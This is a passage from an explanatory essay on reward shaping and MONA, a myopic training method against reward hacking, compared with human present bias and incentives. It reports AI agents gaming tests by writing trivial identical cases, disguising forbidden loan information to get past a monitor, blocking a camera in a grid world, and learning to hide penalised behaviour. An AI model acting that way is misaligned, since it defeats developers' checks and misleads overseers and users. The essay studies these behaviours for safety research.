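Something similar happened in 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016) gives a simplified version in lecture slides. Each move earns −1, and the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. A move forward and a move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal, which gives a one-off reward of 100.

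Adding rewards to guide learning in this way is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, how to do it without changing which behaviour is best. The designer gives each state a potential, Φ, and rewards each move by the change in potential:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In Klassen's example, shaping then adds 3 for moving forward and subtracts 3 for moving back, so a round trip still gives a total reward of −2. The proof subtracts Φ(*s*) from both sides of the Bellman equation. This lowers the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of added reward can change the best behaviour unless the designer knows more about the task.

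Farquhar and colleagues describe approval as a kind of reward shaping. It most closely resembles shaping when the potential is the true value of each state. In the program example, the starting state is worth 7, so writing the tests earns −1 + 8 − 7 = 0, and stopping earns −7. A best action always earns 0 and any other action earns less, so even an agent with a horizon of one step would choose correctly. Subtracting the 7 doesn't affect its choice, because it loses the 7 whatever it does in that state.

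Potential-based shaping and overseer approval have different effects when the designer's estimates are wrong. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping with a potential affects learning in the same way as changing the agent's initial estimates of what its actions are worth. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that the usefulness of shaping depends on those initial estimates and on the task's own rewards. A bad potential can slow an ordinary agent down, but the agent still learns from the real rewards and can eventually correct the error. A MONA agent can't correct the overseer's error in this way, so if the overseer gives the tests an approval of 0.5 instead of 8, the agent will never write them, however well the program would have sold.

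Shaping also can't stop an ordinary agent from reward hacking. If a hack brings the highest total reward before shaping, it still does afterwards.

### Rewards for steps and rewards for answers

Researchers who train language models to reason can similarly reward either the outcome, such as a correct final answer, or the process, by scoring each step of the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues compared the two in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Rewarding outcomes produced correct answers with less labeling, but feedback on the process helped when the reasoning also had to be correct. They recommend rewarding outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of success exists and rewarding the process otherwise.

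Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for process feedback in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They trained reward models, which score a language model's solutions, on judgements of either the steps or the outcome. For each problem, they then selected the solution that each reward model scored highest out of 500. The models trained on steps led to significantly better selections, however much training data they had. This tested how well the reward models could recognize good solutions, which is easier than training an agent to maximize their scores.

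An agent trained to maximize such scores may find mistakes in them. According to *VeriGate* (2026), outcome rewards are hard to hack if the checker is trustworthy, but they don't show which steps helped. Learned step scores are more informative but can be biased and hackable. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing learned judges with programmed checks where possible. The distinction between the two kinds of reward has also become less clear. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model is rewarded only for correctly judging whether a final answer is right, which can also make it better at checking the steps.

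MONA and process feedback in ordinary training both reward individual steps, but ordinary training also credits each step with the rewards that come later. An ordinary agent therefore still gains from a step that looks good and sets up a hack. Farquhar and colleagues tested this difference by giving ordinary and MONA agents the same step rewards.

### Writing easy tests

In their main experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved short programming problems in two steps, first writing ten tests and then the program. Another copy of the model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. The reward for the program depended mainly on the share of these tests that it passed. The researchers also ran the programs on separate, reliable tests that did not affect the reward.

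After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat, often by writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a program to sort a list of numbers, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, so the agent's program passed by returning the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program used Python's sorting function. Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more reward on average, but the MONA agents did better on the separate tests.

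The next table shows why. The test-writing reward has a tenth of the weight of the programming reward, as in the experiment, but the other numbers are invented.

| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the program | Total that ordinary training counts | Total that MONA counts for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same easy test ten times | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Ten varied tests | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

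Ordinary training favours easy tests because they make the next step easier. Under MONA, both choices earn the same, so the agent has no incentive to make its tests either easy or thorough. Coverage goes unrewarded, like the untested teaching in the multitask model. The MONA agent probably wrote varied tests because it already tended to before this training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a short horizon can remove a harmful incentive, but weaker evidence that approval can get an agent to invest.

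The setup was also artificial. Gemini was already good at problems like these, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it to act as a bad programmer, which they acknowledge may have affected what it learned. A one-step hack would also still be possible, such as writing a program that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers.

In a second two-step task, reviewing loan applications, ordinary training taught the model to slip forbidden information past a monitor, but MONA did not.

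### A grid world with a noisy overseer

The third experiment varied the quality of the approval. In a grid world called Camera Dropbox, an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent is meant to push in one box and stop. But it can earn more by first blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

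Farquhar and colleagues calculated the ideal approval from a strategy that pushes in a single box. They then added random noise to imitate a poor overseer, and varied how many steps ahead the agent looked. With ideal approval, an agent with a horizon of one step behaved as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera.

As the noise increased, horizon-one agents failed the task more often, because they had nothing else to guide them. A longer horizon helped because the agent could learn from the real reward for the box. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the agent to perform well but too short for it to learn the hack. When the camera was harder to block, longer horizons were safe. But in a real task, nobody knows how many steps the shortest hack takes, so a developer would have to guess cautiously.

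A careless overseer can be worse for safety than none. Agents trained without approval also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval, perhaps because random errors sometimes rewarded moves that led towards the hack.

Another test started with an agent that already blocked the camera every time. MONA training removed this behavior and taught the agent to push in one box. This suggests that MONA changes the agent's incentives as well as keeping it from discovering the hack.

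### Why approval based on outcomes brings the problem back

An overseer could judge whether an action was useful by waiting for its results. In the test-writing example, the overseer could add the program's eventual score to the reward for the tests. The easy tests would then earn 0.1 + 1.0 and the varied tests 0.1 + 0.7, the same totals as in ordinary training, so the agent would go back to writing easy tests.

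The Bellman equation implies that a horizon-one agent with ideal approval maximizes total reward. If the reward is flawed, the strategy that maximizes it may be a hack, so the overseer's approval has to reflect what the overseer wants to happen, not just the score the agent will eventually get. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers knew the intended behaviour and could calculate the approval from it.

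They also tested a less obvious version in the loan task. A separate model, which the training did not change, finished each application after the agent's first step, and the researchers used its result as the approval. The agent could no longer set up a hack for itself to complete, but it learned to write its first step in a way that influenced the other model and again passed on the forbidden information.

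Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| Basis for the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves | Rules out plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Rules out plans whose value the overseer can't see |
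| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the estimate | May foresee the high score from a hack and reward it |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulation or in reality | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | Removes only the hacks that don't work in the simulation |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | Same as ordinary training |

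They expect the second option to be right in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than inventing one. But they tested only a few of the options, so this ranking rests mostly on argument.

The ranking also limits how much developers can use from other work on step rewards. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent is correct, so researchers have estimated the action's value from eventual outcomes. That may be a good way to train a capable agent, but using these estimates as approval would undo much of MONA's protection.

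### An overseer that learned its judgements

Few other researchers seem to have published tests of MONA. In one such test, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the ideal approval with a learned overseer. He trained one simple model to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to the hack, then used the difference between the two predictions as the approval.

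| | Ordinary training | MONA with ideal approval | MONA with the best learned overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About a million | About a million | 1,536 |

The first two columns come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they confirm the published result but don't repeat the training. Only the last column is new. The agent with the learned overseer never hacked, but it also usually failed to do the task.

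Heath warns against taking the 0% as proof of safety, because an agent that can hardly do anything has little opportunity to hack. With several hundred times more training, the agent might have learned to do the task or to block the camera. The learned overseer's approval may also have been too poor a signal for the agent to learn anything from. Most of the results come from single runs in a 4×4 grid, and the table shows the best of several versions.

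His overseer also had to learn from labelled examples of hacking, which a programmer can easily provide in Camera Dropbox. But MONA is meant for situations in which the overseer can't recognize a hack, and there nobody could label the examples. A better test would train the overseer only on people's judgements of which moves seem useful and train the agent for as long as in the original experiment.

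### When to use it

Farquhar and colleagues thought the systems of January 2025 probably didn't need MONA, and advised closer monitoring for reward hacking instead. They believed developers could still notice most hacks and correct the reward in time. They expected this advice to change as systems became more capable, especially if they seemed able to copy themselves.

Monitoring can backfire if developers also use the monitor's verdict as a training reward, because an ordinary agent may learn to hide the penalised behaviour instead of stopping it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. They suggest that MONA could already be worth using in special cases, where even a rare disguised failure would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch every one.

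## How human present bias and engineered AI myopia differ, and which lessons carry over

A student with a beta of 0.6 and a horizon-one agent would both refuse to give up 10 now for a benefit of 15 later. The student values the later benefit at only 9, and the agent's training ignores it. A large enough immediate reward would get either of them to invest. The agent resembles an extremely impatient student in this respect, but the two cases differ in ways that matter to whoever provides the reward.

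The student planned on Monday to revise, so someone who pays her on Thursday to do it is helping her carry out her own plan. That person could also have asked her on Monday which subjects she most wanted to work on. A horizon-one agent's reward contains no such plan, so its overseer has to decide alone which investments are worth making.

The student also bears the loss herself when she gets a worse grade, whereas the loss from an agent's careless tests falls on the developer or whoever uses the program. That is closer to an ordinary externality, like a factory's smoke, than to an internality. Whoever rewards the agent therefore doesn't have to argue that Monday's judgement is better than Thursday's. But the developer, the users and other people may want different things from the program, and the overseer has to choose whose benefit to count.

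Commitment devices appeal to people who know they may break a plan. A horizon-one agent gives no weight to a penalty that arrives at a later step, so it would be indifferent to accepting one, and it would refuse if accepting reduced its immediate reward. A designer who wants to restrict the agent has to impose the restriction.

The payer's aim differs too. A payer would usually like to remove present bias altogether, whereas a designer chooses a short horizon to keep the agent from setting up hacks that take several steps. Heath points out that approval alone can't prevent such hacks, because an agent that plans ahead can work towards influencing the approval it gets later. The designer wants the agent to invest, but only when the overseer can see the point of the investment. An overseer who simply rewarded good results would restore the agent's interest in later scores and its incentive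 to hack.

### Short-sightedness without impatience

People can also neglect the future because they see it poorly. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, model a person who is perfectly patient but can only guess how good or bad later events will be. Her guess about an event *t* days away equals its true value plus a random error, and the variance of the error grows in proportion to *t*. Because she knows that her guesses are unreliable, she moves each one towards the average for events of that kind. If that average is zero, a benefit that is really worth *u* will on average seem to be worth

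$$\frac{u}{1+\alpha t}$$

Here α is the variance of the error at one day's distance divided by the variance of the true values.

Anyone watching her choices would think she discounted the future. Her choices even reverse, as a present-biased person's do. Suppose α is 0.1 and she can have either a benefit of 10 in 30 days or one of 15 in 40 days. Today they seem to be worth 2.5 and 3, so she prefers to wait for the 15. After 30 days, she can have the 10 immediately, while the 15 is still ten days away and seems to be worth 7.5, so she takes the 10.

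Yet she would never pay to bind herself in advance, because she will know more in 30 days than she does now. She behaves like a naive present-biased person, so we can't tell the two apart by their weak demand for commitment. Better information, more experience or more time to think would make her choices more patient, but might not help a naive student, who may know exactly what revision is worth and still put it off.

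Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that poor foresight matters. In a study by Blanchard and Hayden, monkeys choosing between rewards on a computer acted as if a reward lost 10% of its value with every second of delay, but they discounted very little when a task with the same timing took the form of searching for food. Liebman and Luttmer taught older American workers how much their Social Security payments would rise if they retired later, and the workers' labour supply rose by four percentage points over the following year. Present bias may also be involved, and Gabaix and Laibson say it can coexist with poor foresight.

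Better forecasts would not change how a horizon-one agent behaves. Even if it could predict exactly how much time good tests would save, its training would not reward it for saving that time. The overseer has to do the forecasting, and an overseer can be short-sighted in this sense. Suppose the agent loses 5 by taking an action that brings a benefit of 8 ten steps later. If α is 0.1 per step, a careful overseer's estimate of the benefit averages 4, so the agent usually won't take the action.

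Doubling every approval for benefits ten steps away would be a poor remedy, because the agent takes whichever action has the highest total reward. That will often be an action the overseer has overrated, and doubling the approvals doubles the overrating too. Giving the overseer more time or better evidence would work better.

| | Present-biased person | Patient person with poor foresight | Horizon-one agent |
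|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on a later benefit | Reduced by beta | Full, but she tends to underestimate the benefit | None |
| Earlier plan to invest | She makes one and breaks it | She makes one and revises it | None |
| Who bears the loss | Her later self | Her later self | The developer or user |
| Wish for commitment | Only if she is at least partly sophisticated | None | None |
| What would help | Commitment or a corrective payment | Information and time to think | Approval, or a longer horizon |
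| When the help ends | She often returns to old habits | She may keep what she learned | Its policy stays fixed until further training |

### What language models answer about time

Researchers have given language models the kinds of choices economists give people, with conflicting results. *LLM economicus?* (2024) offered models sums of up to $1,000 at delays of one month to 50 years, and all of them discounted the future more steeply than people do. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums later. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which the discount rate falls as the delay grows. This curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones.

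In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (September 2025) asked 12 models to choose between 20 cents in four weeks and a sum in one week that ranged from 20 cents down to 13. In some runs, they first told the model to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini shifted strongly in the intended direction, and some models, including GPT-4o, shifted the wrong way.

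When the researchers asked a DeepSeek model to explain its answer, it replied that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated what a typical person would choose. It had first switched to the later payment when the earlier one fell to 14 cents, but it switched at 16 cents when they repeated the question. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence about how it works, but the changed answer suggests the model had no stable preference to measure.

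Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues gave several models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between money today and a larger sum later (*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, June 2026). The usual formula divides a sum that arrives in *d* days by 1 + *kd* to get its value today. For the human control group in a 1999 study, *k* was 0.013, so $100 in 30 days was worth about $72 today. For a Claude and a Gemini model, *k* was 0.0016, so the same $100 was worth about $95.

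This apparent patience was fragile. When the researchers asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to reason before answering, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week and mentioned the benefits of having the money immediately. When it played a heroin patient, it preferred $47 today to $924 in 160 days. It chose to wait when the later sum rose to $925, though its reasoning was nearly the same.

Another test asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Some questions set a deadline of one to five years, which only the $20,000 could meet. A later version of Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year sum about half the time, because it nearly always picked whichever option came first. The strongest commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and several Claude models, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. So the instability may be partly a weakness of small models, but the stronger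 models' success shows only that they can reason about deadlines.

None of these answers reveals a model's training horizon, meaning which later rewards the training rule counts towards an action. A stated preference is text that a model produces in reply to a question, and it can draw on anything the model has learned from human writing. Rios-Sialer and colleagues shifted one model's preference without any training by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. A single sentence in the prompt had a similar effect on DeepSeek-reasoner. In both cases, the stated preference changed while the training horizon stayed the same.

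A horizon-one agent could therefore give excellent advice about pensions and still skip the tests for its own code. To find out how far ahead an agent looks, a developer can check the training rule and then observe whether the agent takes steps that reduce its immediate reward but would help it later. Observation is necessary because the rule doesn't fully determine the behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's warning that a model trained on short-term reward might still learn to optimize for something while it works through a task.

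### The lessons one by one

In the human cases, most people offered incentives already saw some point in investing, so a well-timed offer could be enough to get them to act. Payers changed the behaviour they paid for more reliably than the result they wanted. The effect tended to end when the offer did, unless people had gained something lasting, such as knowledge or a habit. Payers also had to know which investments were worthwhile, which was harder than it looked.

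| Lesson from people | For a horizon-one agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make the offer when people are able and willing to invest | Changes | The reward has to count towards the step itself, and the agent is no more willing at one time than another |
| A small payment can be enough | Fails | The reward has to cover the whole cost |
| Pay for inputs that are easy to check | Holds, more strongly | Later results earn the agent nothing, and copying them into the approval brings reward hacking back |
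| People neglect work that nobody measures | Holds | The reward gives no other reason to do that work |
| Effects often fade when payments stop | Changes | The policy stays fixed, but further training can undo it |
| People stay with a default | Changes | The agent has no inertia, but a designer can make a step compulsory |
| Find out why people don't invest before paying them | Holds in part | The reward explains a lack of incentive, but not a lack of skill |

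A reward has its full effect on the agent's current step if the training rule credits it to that step, and no effect if the rule credits it to the next one, regardless of when the reward arrives. Walkers in Coimbatore, by contrast, responded about as well to monthly payments as to daily ones.

Rewarding several steps together would also fail with a horizon-one agent, because a bonus after two steps gives it no reason to take the first. Paying for several days together worked in Coimbatore partly because tomorrow's effort seems light today. A designer could instead treat the two actions as a single step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as large as the overseer can accurately evaluate, but no larger, because a large step can contain a whole hack. The designer could also have the agent count every reward within the next few steps and none after that.

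The student needed a payment of slightly more than 1 to revise, because she already valued the benefit at 9. The agent needs slightly more than 10 in approval, because it gives the later benefit no weight. The overseer can easily provide this, since approval is a number in a training rule and can be set as high as the task requires. Rewarding an action that the agent would have taken anyway also wastes no money, whereas a health service does waste money when it pays people who already walk 10,000 steps. But the overseer needs good judgement, because the agent has no estimate of the later benefit that could offset the overseer's mistakes.

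The human evidence for paying for inputs is modest, and strongest for inputs with a quick, checkable result, such as a finished mathematics module. The argument for rewarding inputs is stronger for a horizon-one agent, because a distant result can't motivate it at all. But the usual argument for paying for outputs, that a pupil may know better than her school how to learn, also applies to AI. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players until they later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer judging each move by its apparent usefulness would have marked it down.

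Agents, like teachers, neglect work that isn't measured. If an agent isn't rewarded for writing tests that cover more of the program, it will cover less whenever varied tests take even slightly more effort to write. Agents can also pursue approval without doing better work. In Farquhar and colleagues' analysis, a horizon-one agent still has an incentive to make its action look more useful than it is, and they warn that letting it explain the action before the overseer judges it can make this kind of hack more likely. The remedy from schools also applies to agents: test some of the work that earns no reward.

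When a company stops paying workers to visit the gym, most of them soon stop going. An agent that has learned to write good tests will not drift back like this, because its policy is fixed once training ends and no longer depends on approval. But the behaviour may disappear in the next round of training if the developer rewards only other things, since test-writing still takes effort and no longer earns reward. Training can remove settled behaviour, as it did with the agent that had always blocked the camera. A fixed policy may also be unreliable in situations unlike those the agent trained on.

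### Investment steps as defaults

Automatic enrolment works largely because opting out is a nuisance that people put off. A horizon-one agent has no such inertia. If writing tests lowers its immediate reward by 1 and skipping them leaves it unchanged, the agent will skip them every time, whichever option the designer calls the default.

But the designer controls the procedure and can remove the option to skip. In the test-writing experiment, the researchers asked the model for ten tests before asking for the program, and deducted a little reward if it wrote fewer. A developer could require an agent to write a plan before changing any files, or to leave notes for whoever continues the task. These requirements resemble Denmark's compulsory pension contributions more than automatic enrolment, because the agent can't opt out.

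A compulsory step guarantees only that the agent does something at that point. The agents that learned to cheat still wrote tests, but simple ones that all had the same correct output, so a program could pass them without solving the whole problem. Something similar but milder happened in pension plans, where many workers stayed at a 3% contribution that was too low for them. A required step therefore also needs some reward for quality.

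Its advantage over approval alone is that the designer decides once that tests are worth writing, so the overseer only has to judge how good they are. But it is rigid. Ten tests are too many for a one-line correction, much as a single contribution rate doesn't suit everyone in a varied workforce.

### Checking why an agent doesn't invest

The designer of a horizon-one agent already knows that the agent lacks an incentive to invest, but the agent may face other obstacles, such as being unable to write thorough tests or not knowing what the program is for.

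The agent may also never try the action that would earn the reward, and reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the agent sometimes produces. Farquhar and colleagues saw this in their loan task when a sign error in one experiment rewarded the model for mentioning an applicant's nationality instead of penalizing it. The agent with ordinary training still didn't mention nationality openly and kept passing the information along in disguise. The researchers think the model was already disposed to avoid mentioning nationality, so it seldom explored that option.

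Raising the approval reward would not help an agent that fails to invest because it lacks practice, and an overseer who saw no improvement might wrongly conclude that the reward was too small. Showing the agent examples of investing would be a better test. If it then started to invest, the obstacle was probably a lack of practice rather than of reward.

### The case against the comparison

Someone could accept all of this and still conclude that the human evidence is of no use for AI, because reinforcement learning doesn't make the agent an offer. A person offered an incentive decides whether to believe the offer and weighs it against tiredness, pride and her friends' opinions. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent so that highly rewarded actions become more likely, and words such as "pay" and "impatient" describe this only loosely. Much of what shaped the results of the field experiments,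 such as whether pupils trusted strangers to come back with the money, has no counterpart in reinforcement learning.

Setting beta to 0 also removes most of what made the human problem distinctive. The conflict between Monday's plan and Thursday's choice depends on a beta between 0 and 1, and so does the effectiveness of a small, well-timed payment. The remaining agent maximizes its immediate reward, and a designer can work out how to reward it from the Bellman equation, without evidence from farmers. On this view, the designer doesn't need the human lessons that carry over, and relying on the others is dangerous. For example, a designer who learned from Kenyan farmers that a small discount is enough would set the approval too low. Results don't transfer reliably even between groups of people, as the Bangladeshi bus fares showed when the programme expanded.

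This argument is strong about the agent but weaker about whoever rewards it. An AI's overseer is often a person or a model trained on people's judgements, and the human experiments also record mistakes by the people who recommend or reward investments. Kenya's Ministry of Agriculture recommended fertilizer that lost farmers money. Japanese officials greatly overestimated how far charitable donations would get people to walk. A rule meant to protect weak pupils in Kenya gave teachers an easy way to raise their scores. None of these mistakes came from the present bias of the farmers, walkers or teachers, so an overseer could repeat them all with an agent that has no human psychology. A proof that assumes the overseer gives the right approval does not cover them. The human evidence is therefore more useful for identifying errors to look for than for deciding how large an approval should be.

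Developers can also test a lesson from research on people more easily than economists could, because they can train copies of the same agent under different rules and repeat each version several times. One useful trial would compare an agent that has to write tests, one that earns approval for writing them, and one under both rules. Developers would then run all the agents' programs on separate tests that don't affect the reward.
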